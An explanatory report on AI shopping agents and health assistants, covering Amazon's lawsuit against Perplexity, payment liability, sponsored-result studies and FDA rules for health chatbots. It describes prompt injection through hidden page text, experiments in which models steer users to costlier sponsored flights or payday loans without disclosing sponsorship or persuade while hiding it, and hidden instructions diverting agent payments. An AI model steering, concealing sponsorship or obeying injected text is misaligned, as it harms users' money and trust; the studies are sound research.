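Amazon argued that agents, like food delivery apps, should respect a business's decision not to take part. This is reasonable for an app that presents itself as a restaurant's partner, but less convincing for an agent that buys something on a customer's behalf with the customer's own money. Amazon also has a commercial motive, because it sells adverts in its search results and they are unlikely to influence an agent.

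United Airlines followed in November with a ban on bookings by AI agents, including those made through travel agencies. It cited security risks and said such bookings might break federal rules, according to *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (Campbell, 2026). The brokerage Charles Schwab and the bank JPMorgan are also blocking agents. Their restrictions are easier to defend, because an agent hijacked by criminals could do far more damage in a bank account than in a shopping cart.

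These disputes also hurt users. If Muse can't search Amazon, its "cheapest headphones" are only the cheapest at the shops that allow it access. That answer may be wrong even if Muse itself is unbiased, and users won't know unless Muse tells them it couldn't search Amazon.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American court case on whether a shop can keep agents out is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud because Comet didn't disclose when it was shopping for a person and because Perplexity refused to stop.

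In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agent, Comet, out of Amazon's password-protected accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered them with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). An appeals court paused the order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

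On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the ruling depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. On the account the court accepted, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Federal hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission, and the court decided that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

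The court also said a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). It left its ruling in place on 10 September, and the case went back to the lower court. Constantin reported that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could be important because the ruling relied on a description of what those servers do.

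The August ruling gives agents only limited protection. It concerned a temporary order and left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service or block agents by technical means. It may not protect Muse or OpenAI's dots. Both run on computers in their makers' data centres, so a shop could argue that Meta or OpenAI, rather than the user, is accessing its website.

If, as the court reasoned, the user is the one visiting Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking Amazon's rules. In a notice shown to people using Muse, Amazon pointed out that customers had agreed to those rules. Amazon is unlikely to sue people for buying things from it, but it could close their accounts.

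### Who pays when a purchase goes wrong

Existing rules cover the simplest cases. If a product arrives broken or never arrives, the buyer can ask the shop for a refund and then dispute the charge with their bank, whether or not an agent placed the order. If a thief uses the card, US law limits a credit card holder's loss to $50.

Recovering a loss is harder if the agent makes the mistake. Suppose a dot orders headphones that don't work with the owner's phone, and the owner approves the order without noticing. The shop sold exactly what the dot ordered, and the Wallet's record proves that the owner authorised it. The owner bears the loss unless the shop accepts returns.

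With delegated purchases, there may be no such moment of approval. If the owner allows up to $150 for headphones and the dot pays $149 for a child's pair, the bank can argue that the purchase was within the limits, and the owner can argue that nobody would have wanted it. It won't help the owner much to claim that a program placed the order, because nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it.

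Banks also worry that customers who regret a purchase will claim they never authorised it. Good records would protect an honest customer whose agent went over its limit and expose a customer who lied. Such records are the main advantage of Google's digital contracts, and OpenAI has promised "clear records of authorization" for delegated purchases.

Records help less if someone deceives the agent. A model reads the text of a web page along with its owner's instructions, and can mistake the page's text for instructions. The seller of counterfeit headphones could hide white text on a white background that tells agents this is the official shop and they should stop comparing prices. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Wallet's review step would catch a changed item or a higher total, but counterfeit headphones at the expected price would look normal, and the purchase would go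 through with a working token and a genuine record.

A buyer who realises the goods are counterfeit should still be able to dispute the charge. But if the seller used the hidden text to promote genuine but overpriced headphones, the buyer has received what they approved. They would have to show that the page misled the agent, and by then the seller may have deleted that text.

According to Fortune (2026), Visa's Forestell said the usual rules might change if the customer's intent and the merchant's processing were both right but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". He said Visa was changing its tokens and the data it collects so that this wouldn't happen. Those changes should prevent some mistakes, but Visa hasn't said who should pay for the rest.

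The company that makes the agent is the obvious candidate to cover losses from the agent's mistakes, because only that company can correct the model. If OpenAI or Meta earned a fee on each sale and bore none of the losses, it would gain from letting its agent make doubtful purchases. Having to refund mistaken purchases would give it a reason to make the agent check with the user before buying.

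## Whether the assistant chooses in the user's interest

An assistant can complete a purchase correctly and still make a poor choice for the user. Suppose someone asks for wireless headphones under $150, and the assistant recommends a $140 pair when a $90 pair would have suited them just as well. If it favoured the more expensive pair because the assistant's company or an advertiser earns more that way, this is steering. The assistant may instead have made an honest error, such as misreading the cheaper pair's battery life. It may also favour a familiar brand even though nobody paid for that, or the seller may have filled the product page with claims designed to fool agents.

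The user is $50 worse off in every case. Researchers can separate the causes by randomly choosing which product has a sponsor. If the assistant then recommends whichever brand is sponsored, neither an error nor a preference for one brand can explain it. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) applies the same idea to unpaid bias. It swapped the displayed names of sources without changing the content, and found that agents favoured some sources among items that met the request equally well. Such a bias can become steering if a company notices it, earns money from it and leaves it in place.

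### An adviser on commission

Human advisers raise the same problem. An adviser might recommend one of two similar funds to a client with $20,000 to invest. The first charges 0.2% a year and pays the adviser nothing, while the second charges 1.2% and pays the adviser $600. A client who chooses the second fund pays $200 a year more in fees and may never learn why the adviser preferred it.

A client who is told about the $600 can ask about cheaper funds or get a second opinion, and some advisers would be too embarrassed to take a payment they had to disclose. But the client still doesn't know how far the money influenced the advice, because the adviser may sincerely think the second fund is better. Disclosure also doesn't stop the payment, so the adviser has the same reason to recommend the fund to the next client.

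The client could instead pay the adviser directly, much as a subscriber pays for an assistant. Or the law could impose a fiduciary duty, which requires the adviser to put the client's interests first. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* favours such a duty for AI agents. It predicts that companies will object that they don't understand their models well enough to guarantee loyalty, and replies that this would be a reason not to release the agents. That seems too strict, since nobody can guarantee a human adviser's loyalty either, and courts deal with breaches when they come to light.

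Disclosure does even less when an agent picks the headphones, because the user may never see the page with the "Sponsored" label.

### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to prioritise those airlines but didn't order it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model had two to offer, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial and ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

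Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. When a model brought up a sponsored flight anyway, the researchers checked whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In a third test, the user was in serious financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost.

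| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Raised a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Suggested a payday loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0 to 1% |

The middle column counts only the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. Claude did best on the other two tests and worst on this one, so a good result on one kind of conflict is weak evidence of how a model will handle another. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose details suggested a privileged background (64% of the time) than to those whose details suggested a disadvantaged one (49%).

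The travel blog View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the test only shows models following instructions, which is usually what people want from them. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a richer customer may be happy to pay more for a better airline. But the sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored airline was no better on average. The objection about instructions is stronger, but it doesn't fit the payday loans, where the system prompt asked for promotion only when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". To recommend a loan under that instruction, a model would have to conclude that an expensive loan helps someone who is already struggling. Claude, given the same prompt, almost never suggested one.

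Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to act only for the customer. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often more than 90% of the time. That result is odd enough to need replicating, but a company that writes "put the customer first" in a system prompt should check that the instruction works.

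Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1%, and for the OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero. Presumably a model is less likely to recommend a $1,300 flight right after listing it beside a similar one for $600. But users have to think of asking for a table, and it helps little when every option is bad, as when it compares only payday lenders. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials.

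Their work also gives reason to be cautious about the precision of such figures. Their first attempt gave a sponsored rate of 4.7%, when they expected about 65%, because the model they used to classify the answers ran out of space before producing a result.

### What a place on the page is worth

An agent on a shop's website chooses from a page that someone else arranged. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that arrangement matters. The researchers built a mock shop showing eight products in two rows of four, randomised the positions, prices and badges, and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose products.

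They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics. It gives each product a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) for all products on the page

The score is the sum of separate effects for the product's position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224. Being in the first column subtracts 0.297, the second adds 0.557, the third adds 0.416, and the fourth adds nothing.

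If all eight products are identical, only their positions affect their chances of being chosen. The product at the bottom right scores 0, and e^0 is 1. The eight products' values of e^score add up to 22.0, so its chance is 1 ÷ 22.0, or 4.5%. It would score 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781 in the second place of the top row. Since e^1.781 is 5.94, its chance there would be 5.94 ÷ 22.0, or 27%, almost six times as high.

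| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Bottom row | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

The same scores give the price difference that would offset the better position. The price term is −1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price, so tripling the price subtracts 1.78 from the score, which almost exactly cancels the gain from the better position. On this model, a $150 pair of headphones in the second place of the top row is about as likely to sell as an identical $50 pair at the bottom right. This extrapolates quite far from an average over many choices. An agent that saw two identical pairs at such different prices would probably notice, and the researchers did find that agents had got better at tasks with one obvious best answer.

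The best position differed between models. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while the top row had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

A "Sponsored" badge lowered a product's chance of being chosen by the agents from 10% to between 8% and 9%, while an "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 20% and 43%. "Overall Pick" is the shop's own endorsement, and a shop can have commercial reasons for giving one. A sponsor that buys a place in the top row gains far more from the position than it loses from the "Sponsored" badge, at least with Claude Sonnet 4.

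### Fast sellers and false claims

Microsoft researchers found another bias that did not come from payment. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. The order of the search results had little effect on the stronger models, but every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. That offer won 60% to 100% of the time, while the third almost never won, an advantage of 10 to 30 times.

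In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from a faster computer than from better food or lower prices. Whoever runs the market could also charge businesses for the chance to answer first, a commercial risk that the simulation didn't include.

The researchers also let some businesses cheat, with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about rivals and hidden instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating businesses. But *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that a popularity claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" cut the accuracy of shopping choices by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points in every model it covers, including Gemini 3 Pro. The stronger models may have ignored boasts in the restaurant orders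 because those orders had strict requirements that a boast couldn't satisfy.

Sellers can also gain an advantage without lying. Allouah and colleagues told a model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one added 21.8 percentage points to a mousepad's market share.

### Newer agents and the cost of careful shopping

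All of these models are old by now. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that agents look at more listings than people do, and that rank has less effect on which listings they inspect than it does for people. Rank affected the agents' final choice mainly at low reasoning effort, when the model did little working-out before acting.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested recent agents on a harder task, using nine mock marketplaces and requests that exactly one product satisfied best. Each agent shopped in a neutral version of the marketplace and in one that used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, preselected extras and prices that leave out part of the cost. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales techniques.

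The marketplaces never promoted the best product, whereas real shops sometimes do, so the fall overstates what users would lose on average. Still, moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top raised its purchases from 0 out of 60 to 48 out of 60, which is alarming for such a small change. Before the move, agents had looked at that product in 45 of 60 runs and rejected it every time.

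In the manipulative version of one marketplace, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 52% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. At low effort, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra did so 12% of the time, and Luna, the smallest, never did. ChatGPT's free users now get a newer Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers get a newer Sol. The new Luna may well be better than the old one, but if the gap between Luna and Sol persists, free users will get the agent that shops can manipulate most easily. Commercial pressure could then harm them even without OpenAI steering their choices, because careful shopping uses more computing.

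Even at high effort, the agent could be manipulated when it had many more products to search. With 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best one in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 manipulative runs, where it always stopped at the first page. Li and colleagues then added software that made the agent establish the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying. The success rate rose from zero to 80%, so a lab could prevent much of this harm without waiting for a better model.

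### What shoppers notice

When people make the final choice themselves, an assistant can easily influence them through what it writes, but position alone has little effect. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search engine and the rest a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

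| How the books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged over everyone. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

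The labels and the warning together lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect may have been small because of how the models persuaded people. In most conversations that ended with a sponsored book, the model had added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Praise for the sponsored book was a much weaker predictor. A label on the sponsored book does not address doubts the model has raised about the others. In an earlier study, Tang, Sun and colleagues' *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people also often failed to recognise adverts woven into a chatbot's answers, even when the answer carried a disclosure.

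The readers didn't seem unhappy with their books. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead, those a model had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others, and learning about the sponsorship lowered the share who kept it by only about 5 percentage points. But the books were cheap and the sponsored ones were no worse than the rest, so these readers lost far less than someone persuaded to buy a flight at twice the price would.

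These results support OpenAI's decision to put adverts below ChatGPT's answers and keep advertisers out of the text. The label on each advert probably matters less than the promise that the answer above it is independent.

### Paid results in real products

The researchers wrote the instructions in all these experiments. The results show what models do when told to favour a sponsor, but they are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or any other lab gives its models such instructions. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) knew of only one audit of adverts in a working chatbot. It found that ChatGPT's adverts appeared below the answer and separate from it, as OpenAI had promised.

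The closest known case in a lab's own product is probably Instant Checkout, where shops that paid OpenAI's fee could have an advantage in the ranking. That advantage would not require persuasive language or an instruction to the model.

Paid content can also enter an answer through an outside tool. Pouryousef and colleagues examined services that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Only 0.57% of the 101,363 services they could open showed signs of carrying adverts, though they couldn't inspect those that require a login. Of the 6,499 adverts they collected, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. An assistant could therefore pass on a paid recommendation without the assistant's maker knowing. The researchers propose a standard marker for each paid item, which the app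 would display even if the model left it out of its answer. This would work only if the services marked paid items honestly.

Outsiders could also test OpenAI's promise that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, now that any business can buy adverts there. A researcher could advertise a product in randomly chosen weeks and ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every week. If the promise holds, the product should appear in the answers equally often whether or not it is being advertised. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% of answers would take roughly 390 answers from weeks with the advert and 390 from weeks without it. The test wouldn't detect whether training had made the model more likely to encourage shopping in general, because that effect wouldn't depend on who was advertising in a particular week.

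## Health information, health advice and diagnosis

People also ask assistants about their symptoms, and a poor answer can do far more harm than bad shopping advice. They ask for three different things. Health information is general and equally true for anyone who asks. Health advice tells a particular person what to do. A diagnosis identifies the condition that person has.

Someone who is always tired could ask for any of the three:

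- **Information:** "What can cause constant tiredness?" A good answer lists poor sleep, low iron, thyroid trouble and depression, among other things.
- **Advice:** "I've been exhausted for a month. Should I see a doctor?" A good answer is yes, with the signs that would make it urgent.
- **Diagnosis:** "I've been exhausted for a month, my periods are heavy and my ferritin is 9. What's wrong with me?" Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and 9 is low, so a good answer is that this is probably iron deficiency.

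A conversation can move from the first question to the third without the user noticing. After listing the causes, the assistant asks how long the tiredness has lasted and what else has changed, as a good doctor would. Each reply makes some causes less likely. After a few exchanges only one likely cause is left, and naming it is a diagnosis, whatever the assistant calls it. Linked medical records shorten the process, because an assistant that can see the ferritin result may bring up low iron in answer to the first question.

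OpenAI said in January 2026 that ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Microsoft has a similar disclaimer in *About Copilot Health*, just after inviting people to ask "what your symptoms might mean". Amazon says its Health AI is not for diagnosis or treatment "without the support of a care provider", but one of its sample questions is about what to do for a sore throat.

These disclaimers are hard to reconcile with the companies' wish for an assistant to recognise when someone needs urgent care. Deciding how urgently a person needs care, known as triage, requires some idea of what might be wrong. Chest pain, for example, is urgent because it could be a heart attack. The companies may simply mean that nobody should treat the assistant's opinion as final, which is sensible. But they probably use the word "intended" because it is important in medical-device law.

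### ChatGPT Health and its redesign

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it was a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memories. Users could link medical records from American providers through b.well, a health data company, along with Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers and Peloton. Instacart could turn a meal plan into a shopping list. ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats in health conversations, but never used information from Health in ordinary chats. A small group tried it first, and everyone else outside Europe could join a waitlist.

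ChatGPT was supposed to suggest moving health conversations to the separate space, but among people with access, more than 70% of these conversations took place elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The redesign of 23 July therefore removed the separation. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on linked health records and wearable readings in any chat. The Health tab remains for linking accounts and correcting mistakes, such as a listed medicine the user no longer takes.

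OpenAI's reason is good, because a food allergy often matters more in a chat about restaurants than in one about health. But the 70% figure doesn't show that people objected to the separation, since some may not have known what it protected. OpenAI could also have kept the separation while letting users carry single facts, such as an allergy, into other chats.

American adults on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans can use the July version on the web and on iPhones. They can link Apple Health, records from many US hospital systems, One Medical (Amazon's chain of clinics) and Function Health, which sells lab tests. Data from other fitness apps arrives through Apple Health.

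OpenAI reported in January that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, and in July that more than 300 million did. ChatGPT's total audience grew from about 800 million to roughly 1 billion over a similar period, so the share asking about health stayed close to 30%. The number of people who have linked a medical record is probably far smaller.

### The other companies' products

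Anthropic launched its version within days of OpenAI's (*Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*, Fortune, 2026). Microsoft opened a waitlist for Copilot Health on 12 March. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) described the product as a separate, secure space.

Google started with its Fitbit wearables. It previewed a health coach built on Gemini in October 2025 and announced links to medical records in March 2026 (Thng, 2026, *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*). It released the coach to subscribers worldwide on 19 May (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Amazon first offered its Health AI to One Medical patients in January. It expanded the service to its main website and app on 10 March (Ticong, 2026, *Amazon Expands Health AI to Its Retail App*).

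| Product | What users can link | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT | Records, Apple Health, Function | US adults, including free users |
| Claude's health connections | Records, Function, Apple Health, Android Health Connect | US subscribers to Pro and Max, as of the January launch |
| Copilot Health | Records, Function, more than 50 wearables | US adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365, in preview |
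| Google Health Coach | Wearables, Apple Health, records | Google Health Premium subscribers, at $9.99 a month |
| Amazon Health AI | Records, health purchases on Amazon | US customers, in stages from March |

Microsoft still keeps health chats separate from the rest of Copilot, a basic design choice on which it and OpenAI now differ. The separation makes Copilot less helpful when a user asks for dinner ideas, because it doesn't draw on their health chats, but it also makes a colleague who sees an ordinary chat less likely to learn about the user's health.

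### What health features could earn

Subscriptions are the most obvious source of income. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all offer their health features to subscribers. Microsoft at first gave free access but planned to charge later, according to Tech Edition's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health to help users interpret medical records*. OpenAI gives Health to free users, but in July it reserved GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model for health, for paying users. The direct income is probably modest. If 1% of those 300 million people bought the $8-a-month Go plan for help with health questions, OpenAI would earn about $290 million a year, less than 1% of its expected revenue for 2026.

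Loyalty may be worth more. Users can easily link their records to a competitor's assistant, especially as Claude and Copilot both get them through the same company, HealthEx. But the user's corrections, family history and months of conversation don't move with the records, so someone managing a long illness would have a good reason to stay with the same assistant.

Partners could also pay to reach patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*, b.well's chief executive, Kristen Valdes, called assistants the "natural digital front door" to healthcare and expected them to offer "shopability" and help people find an appointment with a suitable doctor. A company whose assistant fills that role can charge the clinics and labs it sends patients to. There is no evidence that OpenAI does so, and its July announcement leaves out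 the shopping and fitness partners it had promoted in January, which suggests that they weren't the main point.

Amazon's commercial interest is much clearer. Eligible Prime members get up to five free message consultations with One Medical, and further visits cost $29 each. A membership costs Prime members $99 a year, which is less than the price of four paid visits. Health AI can also send prescription renewals to Amazon Pharmacy and recommend products from Amazon's shop when asked.

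Amazon therefore gains when its assistant tells the tired user to see a clinician. Its policy of passing uncertain cases to a human is good medicine, but it also sells appointments, and the user can't tell which reason mattered more. A company that earns money from engagement gains instead when the user keeps chatting. Commercial pressure could therefore lead to too many referrals at one company and too few at another.

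The largest sums may come from hospitals and insurers rather than consumers. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for hospitals and other health organisations, in January and a version for individual clinicians in April. It has since connected the hospital product to Epic, a widely used medical records system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. Anthropic announced its record links for consumers alongside tools for insurers and hospitals. These tools help insurers review requests for treatment and help hospitals appeal when insurers refuse to pay, so Anthropic can sell to both sides of a payment dispute.

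The companies justify their health features mostly by the need for them. Gross and colleagues cite long waits, a shortage of clinicians and uneven access to care, and they report that Microsoft's consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said health would be "the most important application of AI, full stop", according to Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026). Amazon is more open than most about its commercial motive, and says it built Health AI partly because millions of its customers already search for health products every day.

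Hundreds of millions of people were already asking ChatGPT about their health before they could link any medical records to it. That need is enough to explain why these features exist, without commercial pressure. Commercial pressure may have more to do with who gets them. Someone who can't afford a doctor is poorly served by a feature that requires a subscription, and may have few medical records to link. OpenAI's free version fits the argument about access best, although it works only in the United States.

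### When software counts as a medical device

American law defines a medical device largely by whether its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require evidence that they are safe and effective before they go on sale. A disclaimer helps a company show what it intends, but the FDA also considers how the company advertises the product and what the product does.

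Software can avoid these requirements in three main ways.

Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease isn't a medical device. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, also lets makers of low-risk products claim that healthy habits may help people live well with conditions such as type 2 diabetes. A wearable can notify its owner that seeing a professional may be helpful, but the notice can't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Products that include diagnostic thresholds or treatment guidance also fall outside the policy.

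**Support for professionals.** Software that helps a clinician decide isn't a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must work from ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the reasons. Consumer assistants fail the third condition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

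**Enforcement discretion.** The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some lower-risk software that may be a medical device. Its examples include a symptom checklist that lists possible conditions and advises when to see a professional, and a questionnaire that recommends what kind of facility to visit. The FDA is also generally lenient towards software that helps people manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatments.

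The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation of AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the FDA to make such changes without asking for public comment. But *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the decision-support document isn't a fundamental shift towards deregulation. That seems right for consumer assistants, because the FDA still treats recommendations to patients as a device function.

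European Union law also defines a medical device by its maker's intended purpose, but the definition explicitly includes predicting and monitoring disease. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an outside body before sale. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of its January launch. It gave no reason in the announcement, and strict European data protection law could explain the decision as well as the medical device rules could.

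### A borderline case

If the tired user has linked their records to ChatGPT and asks why they have no energy, ChatGPT could give several kinds of reply in the same conversation.

| Reply | Likely position under the FDA's policies |
|---|---|
| A regular bedtime helps many people feel more rested | Wellness, so not a device |
| Tiredness with heavy periods can come from low iron or thyroid trouble, so see a doctor if it continues | Much like a symptom checklist, which the FDA tolerates |
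| Your ferritin result means that you have iron deficiency | Probably a device function, and no listed exception clearly fits |
| Take this dose of iron every other day | A specific treatment for a patient, closest to the insulin example |

The FDA judges a function by what the company intends it to do, and doesn't normally classify single sentences. OpenAI could argue that it intends only the first two replies and that the others are accidents. That argument is less convincing because OpenAI invites users to link their lab results and promotes ChatGPT's ability to explain them. OpenAI could still say that explaining a result is different from diagnosing a condition, but explaining a ferritin of 9 is almost the same as diagnosing the condition behind it.

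Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device and that the FDA should be required to act. Martin (2026) says its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and that it has no real safeguards against large-scale use for that purpose. Martin has the better argument on whether it meets the definition of a medical device, but whether the FDA should enforce its rules depends partly on how accurate the answers are and what people would do without them.

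The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues the opposite about chatbots for general wellness. It points to a registration fee of $11,423 a year, followed by paperwork on performance and risk and by reports after release. The fee is trivial for OpenAI, though not for a small developer. Testing and review for each significant change to a model would be a greater burden on a large lab, since the labs update their models so often. Strict rules could therefore leave users with an older, worse model for health questions than for everything else.

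The FDA hasn't settled the matter, but in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper changes no policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), but it proposes grading each function partly by how independently it acts, from giving information, to directing the user's actions, to acting alone. Listing possible causes of tiredness would be at the low end of that scale, recommending a dose of iron would be higher, and ordering the tablets for the user would be higher still.

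## How good the health advice is

Advice from an assistant helps someone having a dangerous asthma attack only if the assistant identifies the warning signs and tells the person to go to hospital, and the person goes in time. Most studies test only one of these steps. Models do very well on tests of medical knowledge. They do less well at judging urgency, and in the largest trial with ordinary users, much of the models' medical knowledge was missing from users' final answers.

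### What the models know

The best-known test of medical knowledge in conversation is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader checks that reply against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Physicians write the criteria, and each one carries a number of points, with negative points for harmful content (ashyadav, 2025, *OpenAI Healthbench*).

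score = points for the criteria the reply meets ÷ all the positive points available

Here is an invented rubric for the user who is always tired, has heavy periods and has a ferritin of 9.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that iron deficiency is likely | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor to find the cause | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as chest pain | +5 | No | Yes |
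| Recommends a high dose of iron without any checks | −6 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |

Two replies can get similar scores even when one leaves out the warning signs and the other recommends a risky dose. Averaging over thousands of conversations hides even more. A model that scores 80% on 99 conversations and zero on one about a stroke still averages 79%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that frontier models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably.

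OpenAI uses its own GPT-4.1 as the grader. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. By April 2025, replies from OpenAI's models were scoring higher than replies written by physicians. But doctors rarely write long chat messages, and replies that cover everything tend to score higher on a rubric with many items.

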